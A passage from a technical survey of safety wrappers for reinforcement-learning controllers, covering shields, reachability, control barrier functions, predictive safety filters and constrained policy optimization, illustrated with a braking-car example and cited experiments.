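For each safe state, the shield stores the actions that lead to another safe state. At 5 cells and speed 2, for example, the policy may brake or hold its speed but not accelerate, since that would lead to 2 cells at speed 3. While the plant is running, the shield only has to look up the current state.

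The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, but each additional variable multiplies the number of states. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle billions of states, and that designers can often shrink the model by leaving out variables that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination.

A worst-case shield may find no safe action, for example if it has to assume that a sensor can fail at any time. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if, with the safest behaviour afterwards, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε. This limits the risk of each decision but not of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with ε = 0.1 and four steps, in which action A is harmless and action B has a 10% chance of disaster. The shield allows B at every step because the policy could choose A from then on.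 A policy that takes B at all four steps has a 34% chance of disaster.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

For plants with continuous states, engineers can compute the safe set from a value function. Let ℓ(x) be the present distance from the constraint, which is d for the car. The function V(x) is the smallest such distance that will ever occur if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. In discrete time it satisfies

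V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

and the safe set consists of all states with V(x) ≥ 0. While the car moves towards the wall, V = d − v²/10, which is the distance that would remain after full braking. A negative value is the distance by which the car would overshoot.

Accounting for the worst-case disturbance makes the wrapper intervene earlier. Suppose a slope or gust of wind can add up to 0.5 m/s² towards the wall. The guaranteed deceleration then falls to 4.5 m/s², and V becomes d − v²/9. The first request for +2 m/s² could now leave the car 28.39 m from the wall at 16.25 m/s, with a stopping distance of 29.3 m. The wrapper would therefore reject this request, which it passed when the model had no disturbance.

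An algorithm normally computes V on a grid of states before the plant starts. During operation, the wrapper applies the policy's actions unchanged inside the safe set. At the edge of the set, it instead applies the action that maximises V, which steers the plant away from danger as strongly as possible. The method works for nonlinear plants and for safe sets of any shape.

Like the earlier grid-based search for a safe region, the method is practical only for plants with few state variables. Krasowski and colleagues put the limit at four unless the plant has a special structure. The algorithm must also recompute V when the surroundings change, such as when an obstacle appears. Set-based reachability analysis avoids the grid by enclosing all possible future states in simple geometric shapes. For most shapes, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables,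 but the analysis cannot represent arbitrary safe sets.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h describes the safe set by a formula, with h(x) ≥ 0 inside the set and h(x) = 0 on its edge. The wrapper limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive number. Far from the edge h is large, so the plant may approach quickly. On the edge h is zero and may not fall further. The wrapper chooses the action closest to the policy's request that satisfies this inequality.

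The calculation is easy if the plant has the form ẋ = a(x) + b(x)u, in which the action enters linearly. The problem is then

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (a(x) + b(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. For the car, h = d − v²/10 gives dh/dt = −(v/5)(5 + u), so the condition becomes

u ≤ 5αh/v − 5

With α = 5 per second, the wrapper trims even the first request and then moves steadily towards full braking.

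| Time (s) | Policy's request (m/s²) | Switching wrapper | Closest action that keeps the car in S | Barrier function, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +1.88 |
| 0.1 | +2 | −5 | +1.59 | −1.62 |
| 0.2 | +2 | −5 | −5 | −3.29 |
| 0.3 | +2 | +2 | −5 | −4.12 |
| 0.4 | +2 | −5 | −5 | −4.54 |

A smaller α makes the wrapper intervene earlier and more gently. With α = 1, it would already brake at 3.6 m/s² in the first step. A larger α leaves the policy's actions unchanged for longer but requires a more abrupt correction. The formula assumes the wrapper can adjust the action continuously. With α = 10, the formula would allow 1.62 m/s² at the second step, but a controller that holds each action for 0.1 seconds can safely apply at most 1.59 m/s².

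Hobbs and colleagues compared switching with barrier functions in simulation on a similar problem, also at ten steps a second. The barrier wrapper intervened more smoothly but kept the plant slightly further from the edge of the safe set.

The difficult part is finding h. For the car, the obvious choice h = d fails because its rate of change, −v, does not contain u, so no action can satisfy the condition when the car is moving too fast. A valid h must describe a control-invariant set, and Krasowski and colleagues note that the effort of constructing one can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Engineers can avoid an explicit formula by deriving the condition from simulated runs of a backup controller, but the wrapper then has more to calculate at each step.

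### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter does not need a large safe set in advance. At each step, it searches for a plan that begins as closely as possible to the policy's request and ends somewhere safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, first set out a version for a plant with an exact model:

minimise ‖u_des − u₀‖ over the planned actions u₀, u₁, u₂, …

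The plan must start at the current state, follow the model, satisfy the constraints at every step and end after N steps in a terminal set. The terminal set is a small set of states in which a known controller can keep the plant safe for ever.

1. The filter tries to solve this problem with N steps. If a plan exists, it applies the first action. If the policy's request is safe, that first action is the request itself.
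2. If no plan exists, the filter solves the problem again with one step fewer. The rest of the previous plan always satisfies the shorter problem. After each further failure, the filter shortens the plan again.
3. If the plan runs out, the plant is in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over.

For the car, the terminal set could be "at rest in front of the wall". Full braking reduces the speed by 0.5 m/s per step, so a 20-step plan can stop the car only from 10 m/s or less, and the filter would find no plan at 16 m/s. To pass the first request, the filter needs a 34-step plan, with one step to accelerate and 33 to stop. If the terminal set is d ≥ v²/10, a one-step plan is enough. A designer can do more work beforehand to find a larger terminal set, or have the wrapper compute longer plans during operation.

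When the model is uncertain, the real plant drifts away from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for this by tightening the constraints for later steps. At step i of the plan, the filter reduces each limit by the fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ)

where ε sets the size of the tightening and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can bring the plant back to the plan. The filter also rejects plans that pass through states where the model is too uncertain. If the remaining model error is small enough and the first problem has a solution, the plant satisfies its constraints at all times with at least the probability that the designer specified.

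They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum, which the policy had to learn to swing upright without passing the top by more than 5°. The initial data covered only positions near the bottom. With ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and N = 20, the limits at the end of a plan were 38% tighter than the real ones. The policy learned the task in eight attempts, about 30 seconds in total, without breaking a constraint. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the constraints. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. They used random simulation to choose how much to tighten the limits, instead of deriving the amount from a proven error bound.

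### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding replaces the search for a plan with a single simulation. The engineer provides a backup controller and a backup set, a small set of states in which that controller keeps the plant safe. At each step, the wrapper predicts the next state under the policy's action, then simulates the backup controller from there for N steps. It lets the action through if the simulated run satisfies the constraints and ends in the backup set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

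For the car, the backup controller brakes fully, and the backup set contains the states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall. In the simulation after the second request, the car stops 14 cm beyond the wall, so the wrapper brakes. The result is the same as with the switching wrapper, but the engineer doesn't need the formula for S. For an aircraft, simulating one recovery manoeuvre is usually manageable, even though finding the whole safe set may be impossible.

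Hobbs and colleagues add that the backup controller needs no safety proof if the wrapper keeps the last simulated run that passed the check. When the backup controller fails to find a new safe run, the plant can follow the stored one. Even a neural network can then serve as the backup controller, since the wrapper checks its proposals before using them. However, simulation errors can accumulate, so the prediction becomes less reliable as the recovery takes longer.

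Standard backup controllers also ignore the policy's task, and a robot that stops at every predicted collision may get little done. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a small change to the robot's plan. Its wrapper supervises a four-legged robot's foot placement. Three times a second, it simulates the whole robot for the next five footsteps. If it predicts a collision, it tests batches of 512 alternative foot placements and sends better ones to the policy, which still controls the joints 50 times a second.

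In simulated clutter, the robot still touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per run on average, fewer than with a barrier function or Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The wrapper used a detailed model of the robot, while those two methods had to use a much simpler one. The wrapper also reduced collisions on the real machine. But it offers no hard guarantee, because it treats the constraints as penalties and searches by random sampling. The other methods can provide a proof, but only about the simplified robot.

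### Masking, projecting and replacing actions

Krasowski and colleagues classify wrappers by how they change an action, whichever method supplies the safety check.

**Masking** removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If a policy gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.6, "hold speed" 0.3 and "brake" 0.1, and accelerating is unsafe, the mask removes "accelerate" and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25. For continuous actions, a simple mask compresses the full range into the safe one. At the car's second step, a range from −5 to +2 m/s² would become −5 to +1.59 m/s². A request to coast at 0, which was already safe, would become light braking at 0.29 m/s².

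**Projection** leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe action. It reduces the car's second request from +2 to +1.59. Barrier functions and predictive safety filters usually work this way. Some designers build the projection into the policy network as its last layer.

**Replacement** discards the unsafe action and uses either a backup action, as in Simplex and model predictive shielding, or a randomly chosen safe one.

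Projection changes the requested action as little as possible at the current step, but it can leave fewer safe actions at the next step than replacement does. If the wrapper projects the request, the car ends up on the edge of S, where only full braking is safe. If the wrapper instead replaces the request with full braking, it would pass any request up to about 1.80 m/s² at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues observed the same problem in their experiments, where a few unsafe requests in a row left the projected policy with very few safe actions.

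They compared the methods on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, which had to hover in a vertical plane despite disturbances. All wrappers used the same control-invariant set. They trained policies with five algorithms and ten seeds each. Every wrapper prevented all constraint violations, while the unprotected policies kept violating constraints even after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions.

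Projection was also harder to run, because small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues recommend it mainly to engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller. Their two simulated tasks are a narrow basis for a general ranking, and they ask for tests on more complex plants.

### What the policy learns from an override

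If the wrapper is active during training, the designer must decide what to record when it changes an action. Könighofer and colleagues recommend linking the reward to the action that the plant received. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, doing so helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement. The effect was clearest for PPO, an algorithm that assumes its data come from its current policy. Replacement actions violate this assumption because they come from the wrapper.

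The best results came from recording the policy's original action and subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the wrapper intervened. This also reduced the policy's reliance on the wrapper. In 30 test runs on the pendulum, a PPO policy that chose from a fixed list of actions and was trained on projected actions still needed correction in 28% of its steps. With the penalty, the rate was below 1%. Both policies were equally safe under the wrapper, so an engineer could not tell from the number of violations alone that the first had not learned to avoid unsafe actions itself.

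The table compares the families. Every guarantee in it assumes that the real plant stays within the model and its stated error bounds. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical fault can change the plant's behaviour enough to invalidate the original design.

| Wrapper | Model needed | Work beforehand | Work at each step | Growth with number of state variables | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
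| Simplex with a known safe region | Plant under its backup controller | Backup controller and the region in which it is safe | One prediction and a check | Cheap to run; large regions are hard to find | Constraints hold for all time |
| Shield | Finite number of states, with or without probabilities | Backward search for dangerous states | Look-up | Exponential | Absolute, or a risk limit for each decision |
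| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Nonlinear model with bounded disturbances | Value function on a grid | Look-up; strongest safe action at the edge | Exponential; usually impractical above four | Constraints hold under the worst disturbance |
| Control barrier function | Equations in which the action enters linearly | A valid function h | Quadratic program | Cheap to run; finding h can be exponential | Constraints hold for all time if h is valid |
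| Predictive safety filter | Predictive model with an error bound | Terminal set and its controller | Optimisation over N steps | No grid; cost rises with model size and N | Constraints hold for all time, or with a stated probability |
| Model predictive shielding | Simulator of the plant | Backup controller and a small backup set | One simulation of N steps | No grid; cost follows that of the simulator | Constraints hold for all time if the simulation is accurate |

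## When does a safety wrapper fail?

A safety wrapper relies on a prediction, so it can allow a dangerous action when its model, its state estimate or its list of hazards is wrong. Even with a correct prediction, it may find no safe action or find one too late. A wrapper that enforces every limit can also prevent the plant from performing its task.

### Model error

The wrapper in the car example assumed that the brakes could decelerate the car by 5 m/s². Suppose the road is damp and allows only 4 m/s². After the first request, the car is 28.39 m from the wall and moving at 16.2 m/s. The wrapper calculates a stopping distance of 26.2 m, but the real one is 16.2²/8 = 32.8 m. Even if the wrapper brakes fully from this moment on, the car hits the wall at

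√(16.2² − 2 · 4 · 28.39) ≈ 5.9 m/s

A wrapper that only reduces the second request to 1.59 m/s² loses another tenth of a second, and the car hits the wall at about 7.3 m/s. The proof behind the wrapper is correct, but it requires the car to start inside the safe set. The car started outside that set, because it needed 32 m to stop on this road and was 30 m from the wall.

The usual remedy is to tighten the limits so that the plant stays safe for every error up to an assumed size. For the car, this means planning as if its brakes were weaker than they probably are.

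| Braking assumed | Distance required at 16 m/s | Highest speed allowed 30 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 25.6 m | 17.3 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 32.0 m | 15.5 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 51.2 m | 12.2 m/s |

A wrapper that assumes braking at 4 m/s² loses performance whenever conditions are good. On a dry road, it holds the car about 11% below the highest safe speed at every distance. A fixed buffer would work poorly instead, because the extra distance needed on the damp road grows from 1.6 m at 8 m/s to 6.4 m at 16 m/s.

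A predictive safety filter must allow for errors that build up along its plan. Take the plant xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, where the unknown error w is at most 0.05 in magnitude and x must stay between −1 and 1. The filter plans as if w were zero, and a feedback with gain 0.218 pulls the plant back towards the plan. At each step, the gap between plant and plan shrinks to 0.882 of its size and then grows by at most 0.05. The gap can therefore never exceed 0.05/(1 − 0.882) = 0.42, so the plan must stay between −0.58 and 0.58. If the error could reach 0.12, the gap could exceed 1, and the filter would have no feasible plan.

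Engineers therefore have a reason to assume a small error. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how far a small real drone departed from their filter's linear model. The largest error in one step was 0.127, but they treated the largest values as outliers and set the bound at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. The filter's proof therefore does not cover the flights in which the error exceeded that bound.

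A filter with a poor model can do more harm than no filter. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a predictive filter that used a linear approximation of a simulated cart-pole's motion. In one tracking test with strong noise on the commands, the cart-pole broke its limits in 23% of steps without the filter and 68% with it. They attribute this to the filter's short planning horizon, so the approximate model may not be the only cause.

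Another remedy is to check the model during operation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer use a theorem prover to derive a monitor that compares each observed step with the verified model. While the steps match the model, the learning algorithm may choose only actions that the proof covers. After a mismatch, the proof no longer shows which actions are safe, so the algorithm may choose any action, and a reward encourages it to return to conditions the model describes. Fulton and Platzer prove safety only for runs in which the monitor never reports a mismatch.

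On the damp road, such a monitor would detect the error when the car first braked hard and its speed fell by 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second instead of 0.5. By then the car could no longer stop in time. Gentle driving would not reveal the error, because it does not test the grip that an emergency stop needs.

### Wrong state estimates

In the car example on dry ground, the wrapper rejected the second request because the car would have had 14 cm too little room to stop. If the sensor had overestimated the distance to the wall by 20 cm, the wrapper would have approved the request, and the car would have hit the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

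To prevent this, the wrapper can check the worst state consistent with its measurements. Suppose the distance reading may be wrong by up to 1 m and the speed reading by up to 0.5 m/s. At a measured 16 m/s, the wrapper must require a distance of 16.5²/10 + 1 = 28.2 m instead of 25.6 m.

Most plants have some state variables that no sensor measures, so the filter needs a bound on the error of an estimate. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, combine a predictive filter with an estimator that updates such a bound e at every step:

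eₖ₊₁ = ρeₖ + σ

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the estimator corrects old errors, and σ is the most that new noise and disturbances can add. The bound settles at σ/(1 − ρ). The filter also calculates bounds from recent measurements and uses the smallest of them all. It then accepts a plan only if every possible state within that bound satisfies the constraints, with an allowance for disturbances while the plan runs.

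Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig prove that their safety filter maintains the constraints at every step if the first planning problem has a solution and the first error bound is correct. They tested the filter only on a simulated mass on a spring, measuring just its position. Without the filter, the commands immediately pushed the mass past its limit. With it, the mass stayed within the limit for all 60 steps. The proof assumes a known limit on the noise, so the filter can still fail if a sensor drifts beyond that limit or an attacker falsifies its readings.

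### No admissible action

A wrapper may also demand more than the actuators can deliver. Suppose an engineer chooses the barrier function h = d − v²/16, which would be correct for brakes of 8 m/s². The condition on the action becomes

u ≤ 8αh/v − 8

With α = 5, a car moving at 16 m/s may hold its speed until it is 19.2 m from the wall, although it needs 25.6 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from there, it hits the wall at 8 m/s. As the car gets closer, the condition requires more than the 5 m/s² its brakes can deliver, and the optimisation has no solution. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that barrier functions typically do not guarantee commands within the actuators' limits. The engineer has to include those limits when constructing h, which makes the calculation harder and the safe set smaller.

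Predictive filters respect actuator limits by design, but a disturbance can push the system into a state from which no plan satisfies the tightened constraints. Both the filter of Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig and that of Wabersich and Zeilinger then shorten the plan. This preserves the guarantee if the disturbance was within the assumed bound.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead softened the constraints on the state, so that their filter could let the drone exceed a limit at a high penalty. The optimisation then always had a solution, which made it possible to fly the real drone. But the simulated drone broke the limits in about 0.2% of training steps.

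In the tests by Yin and colleagues, the predictive filter found no solution under the strongest noise, even on a linear plant with two states. With an exact model and a valid terminal set, a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. The filter probably lacked one of these, so its failure is weak evidence against predictive filters in general.

### Missed deadlines

A safety wrapper can fail by computing the correct action too late. Suppose the car is on the edge of its safe set, 25.6 m from the wall at 16 m/s, and the wrapper misses one 0.1-second deadline, so the policy's request for +2 m/s² goes through. The car is then 23.99 m from the wall at 16.2 m/s, and it hits the wall at about 4.7 m/s despite full braking.

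Simulations can hide this problem because the simulated plant pauses until the calculation finishes. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a filter for robot arms that works from camera images. In simulation, the filter checks the robot's action 25 times a second, which leaves 40 milliseconds for each check. One full calculation takes 73 milliseconds on the graphics processor used in the paper, so a real robot with the same hardware would need a slower control rate or a faster filter.

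A system can guard against a slow wrapper by applying a safe default action unless the wrapper approves the policy's action in time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022), the search for a plan has a time limit, and the robot brakes if the search fails. The robot therefore stops unnecessarily whenever a safe plan exists but the search does not find it.

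The wrapper can also start each calculation one step early, using a prediction of the plant's state at the time the answer will be ready. This gives it more time, but the margin must also cover the prediction error.

### Hazards missing from the specification

A wrapper enforces only the constraints that somebody wrote down. The car's wrapper allows a speed of 14 m/s at 20 m from the wall, because the car can stop in 19.6 m. If the wall is replaced by a lorry reversing towards the car at 3 m/s, the two collide, because the lorry covers 8.4 m in the 2.8 seconds the car takes to stop. Even if the car stopped in time, the lorry could still hit it, because being at rest was a safe final state only when the obstacle could not move.

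The proof by Selim and colleagues relies on the same assumption. Their filter accepts a plan only if no linear plant consistent with the data could hit an obstacle while following it. The proof requires obstacles to stay still during a run, as they did in the tests. In simulation without the filter, a wheeled robot collided in 17% of runs and a drone in 22%. With the filter, neither collided.

Engineers can account for moving obstacles by assuming a limit on their speed and checking every movement possible within it. But the further ahead the wrapper checks, the larger the area an obstacle might reach. In heavy traffic, a wrapper that guards against every possible movement may prevent the car from moving.

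### Safe but stuck

A robot can move in any direction on a flat floor, and its action u is its velocity, so ẋ = u. Its goal is the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). The policy outputs the velocity (−x₁, −kx₂), which leads to the goal from any starting point if k is positive and nothing is in the way.

Suppose the robot arrives at (4, 0), on the far side of the obstacle. The policy outputs a velocity of (−4, 0), straight into the obstacle. A barrier function allows only velocities that do not point inwards, and the closest allowed velocity to the policy's output is zero. The robot stops, even though the policy keeps commanding it to move. Control engineers call such a point an undesired equilibrium.

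This matters if robots that arrive slightly to one side also end up at (4, 0). At a small angle θ from that point, measured round the obstacle's centre, the robot slides along the edge away from the point at a speed of (4 − k)θ. If k is 1, it slides round the obstacle and reaches the goal, but if k is 5, the speed is negative, so it slides back to (4, 0) and stays there. Either policy would reach the goal without the obstacle, and the wrapper prevents a collision in both cases.

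*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, April 2026) proposes adjusting the policy and wrapper together. The algorithm simulates many runs under the wrapper and measures how far the robot remains from its goal. It then adjusts the policy's gains, the barrier function's α and the weights that determine which corrections the wrapper selects.

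They tested it on three planar problems with the same simple dynamics as the robot above:

- In a circular safe area, the original design had two undesired equilibria, one of which attracted nearby paths. They observed none after training.
- With a single round obstacle, the undesired equilibrium attracted nearby paths before training and repelled them afterwards.
- With five elliptical obstacles in a box, three of the four undesired equilibria were attracting before training. Those that remained afterwards were all repelling.

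After training, every sampled path in the three problems reached the goal. The proof shows only that if the initial policy is stabilizing without the wrapper, it remains so after every update. It does not show that training removes the attracting equilibria under the wrapper. With a linear policy and a single round obstacle, at least one undesired equilibrium must remain, so the best possible result is a repelling one.

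The method also needs a linear model of the plant and a linear policy. For a neural network, an engineer could add a planner that chooses a way round the obstacle, but the planner's decisions would need testing too.

### Policies trained without the wrapper

A wrapper changes the plant that the policy controls. A policy trained without the wrapper may keep outputting actions that the wrapper rejects, which leads to poor performance and jerky motion. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this on a simulated drone that had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the figure perfectly would have violated them.

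The study compared ordinary training, using various penalties for breaking a limit, to a method that changed training in three ways. The filter corrected unsafe actions during training, the reward fell by α times the squared size of each correction, and every run began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The study trained each version with five seeds and tested it from 100 starting states. The highest possible return was 250.

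| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Ordinary, penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| With filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| With filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |

Jerkiness here is how much the commands changed from step to step. Filtering during training raised the return by 7% over ordinary training without a penalty, but by only 2% over the best ordinary policy. The returns had standard deviations of about 14 or more, so the 2% difference may be due to chance. The reduction in violations during training is much clearer, and it matters most for training on a real machine.

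In the final simulated tests, every policy broke a limit without the filter and none did with it. The policy trained with α = 1 had come to depend on the filter, and its return collapsed to 31.2 without it. A larger penalty for corrections prevented the collapse but not the violations. An operator who switches off a wrapper because it is a nuisance may therefore have a policy that can't do the task or stay within the limits.

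Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the policy needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. On the real drone, filtered training raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1 out of 375. An ordinary policy trained with a penalty of 1 for breaking a limit reached 311.7 and flew more smoothly, so a simple penalty achieved most of the benefit on this easier task.

### Wrappers that learn their own model

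If no good model of the plant is available, the wrapper can learn one from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a form of model predictive shielding in which a Gaussian process replaces the simulator. For each step of the predicted recovery, the Gaussian process gives a region that should contain the state with high probability, and the wrapper checks the whole region.

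Calculating these regions directly is much quicker than random simulation. A wrapper that relied on simulation would need about 4,600 failure-free runs to show, with 99% confidence, that an action has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing.

Goodall proves a lower bound on the probability that a whole run is safe. If each decision has a risk of at most 0.0001, a 1,000-step run is safe with at least 90% probability. The theorem assumes that the engineer already has the backup controller and its invariant set, and that the predicted regions are reliable. Their reliability depends on smoothness assumptions that are hard to verify. The true uncertainty must also be close to a normal distribution, which Goodall checked only by experiment.

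In ten simulated tasks, the wrapper prevented all violations by the end of training. But violations occurred early on, while the Gaussian process was still inaccurate, so the method does not protect a real machine from the first trial onward.

The tests also included Hopper, a simulated robot that must hop forward without falling. The wrapper intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright for the whole run and earned the full 1,000 points for that, but none for hopping forward. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and the small set of states in which it is provably safe. Learning a better model would not by itself enlarge that set.

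### Wrappers that learn a safety rule

Yin and colleagues trained a filter by reinforcement learning without giving it a model. The filter solves a quadratic program of the same form as a predictive filter's, but with learned coefficients. The reward penalises violations and unnecessary corrections. On the cart-pole, the filter needs about 36 times fewer arithmetic operations per step than the predictive filter.

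The fixed form makes a proof possible after training. For a linear plant xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ and a chosen safe set, an engineer can search for the state and request that would bring the next state closest to leaving the set, or furthest outside it. If this worst case stays inside, the filter is safe for every request at every later step. The exact search is hard, but standard methods can calculate a cautious bound on the worst case.

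This check requires the model, A and B, which training was meant to do without. It also assumes that the filter solves its quadratic program exactly, but the filter is designed to stop after about ten iterations to save time. Yin and colleagues do not report completing the check for any of their filters.

The reported simulations had zero violations on three plants, with 100 runs in each test condition. One of the plants was the nonlinear cart-pole, which the theorem does not cover. For each condition, 100 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3% per run.

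Even writing down the state is difficult when a robot sees its surroundings through cameras. A latent-space filter uses a neural network to compress the images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns a safety value from it. CrossSafe, a latent-space filter by Tabbara and colleagues, learns to approximate the Hamilton–Jacobi value function. If the estimated value of a requested action is negative, a second learned policy replaces the action.

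The simulated tests covered five two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls. In every test, an extra obstacle stood on the planned path, and the ordinary controller ignored it.

| Controller | Runs with a collision | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| CrossSafe, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| CrossSafe, robot left out of training | 49.8% | 29.4% |

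The CrossSafe filter reduced collisions on average, but on one of the robots left out of training the collision rate rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter offers no formal guarantee. The Hamilton–Jacobi method's safety guarantee relies on a value function that is correct at every state, but CrossSafe estimates its value function from a limited number of runs.

The discount factor may be part of the problem. Training used a value of 0.9 at 25 steps a second, so a collision one second ahead counts only about 7% as much as an immediate one.

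## Can the policy itself be trained or proved to be safe?

A safety wrapper corrects a policy's actions without changing the policy. Engineers can also try to make the policy itself safe, either by including safety constraints in training or by proving properties of the finished network. Constrained training works on complicated robots but normally gives no guarantee about any single run. Proofs give guarantees, but so far mainly for small plants and short periods.

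### A limit on average cost

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c for each step and a limit d. The cost measures only danger, for example 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

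J_C(π) = E( c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ) ≤ d

This limit applies to the average over runs. Ignoring discounting, suppose d allows one unsafe second per run. A policy that is unsafe for one second in every run meets the limit, and so does one that is safe in 99 runs and unsafe for 100 seconds in the hundredth. Discounting weakens the limit further, because unsafe steps late in a run count for little.

Exceeding the safety limit in some runs may even be part of the best policy. Suppose a robot can take a safe route with a return of 50 or a faster one with a return of 100 and ten unsafe seconds. If the limit is an average of one unsafe second per run, the best policy takes the fast route in one run out of ten. Its average return is 55, and it exactly meets the limit.

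### Penalties that adjust themselves

The simplest way to enforce the limit is to subtract ν times the cost from the return, where ν is a fixed penalty. In the example, the fast route is then worth 100 − 10ν, so the policy always takes it if ν is below 5 and never takes it if ν is above 5. A small change in ν around 5 therefore changes the average from ten unsafe seconds to none.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) found the same sensitivity in a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned its reward by running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. With a penalty of 1, it ran well but constantly broke the constraint. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

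Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. After each change to the policy, the algorithm sets

ν ← max{ 0, ν + α(J_C(π) − d) }

where α is a small positive number. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it is below it. In the route example, ν would settle around 5. But the penalty changes only after the cost has changed, so the policy can exceed the limit for a while. This happened to the four-legged robot, which was nearly within its limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates into training.

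If the cost limit is zero, the penalty ν can never fall, because the cost is never negative. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the result then depends heavily on the initial penalty. If it is too small, the policy may be unsafe, and if it is too large, the policy may remain too cautious to do its task.

### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed, tries to stay within the limit throughout training. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated return that meets two conditions:

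- Its estimated cost is at most d.
- Its action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most δ on average, as measured by a standard quantity called the KL divergence.

The second condition matters because the algorithm estimates the new policy's cost from runs of the old one, and these estimates are reliable only when the two policies are similar. If no nearby policy appears to meet the limit, the algorithm ignores the reward and reduces the cost.

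Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far an exact update can exceed the limit:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the average change in expected cost from taking one action from the new policy and then following the old one, in the state where this change is largest. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is d + 140. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the largest possible discounted cost is only 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. They also derived a stricter update that provably stays within the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

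In simulations with a point mass, the four-legged robot and a humanoid, CPO kept the average cost close to the limit. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it or was too cautious earlier. Both methods controlled only the average cost, so neither result shows that individual runs were safe.

### How often constrained policies break the limit

Researchers often count a policy as safe when it stays within its cost budget. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated tasks at three difficulty levels. They called a policy safe if its average cost per run was below 25. In tasks where each step in contact with an obstacle costs 1, a policy could touch obstacles for 24 steps in every run and still count as safe.

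Even by this standard, no method was best everywhere. A Lagrangian version of the PPO algorithm stayed within the budget in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but it had the highest return among the safe policies in only two. P3O, a method inspired by CPO, had the highest return among the safe policies in eight but stayed within the budget in only 71%. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods tested learned a meaningful policy from camera images, including those that ignored safety.

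Wagner and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of runs without a single violation. They set the cost limit to zero for the existing methods and compared them with their own, SB-TRPO. Each SB-TRPO update has to achieve only a fixed fraction (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction available among nearby policies, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. The table shows results for two simulated vehicles and a swimming robot. In the last column, any run with a violation counts as a return of zero.

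| Method | Car Circle, safe runs | Point Goal, safe runs | Swimmer, safe runs | Point Goal, safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
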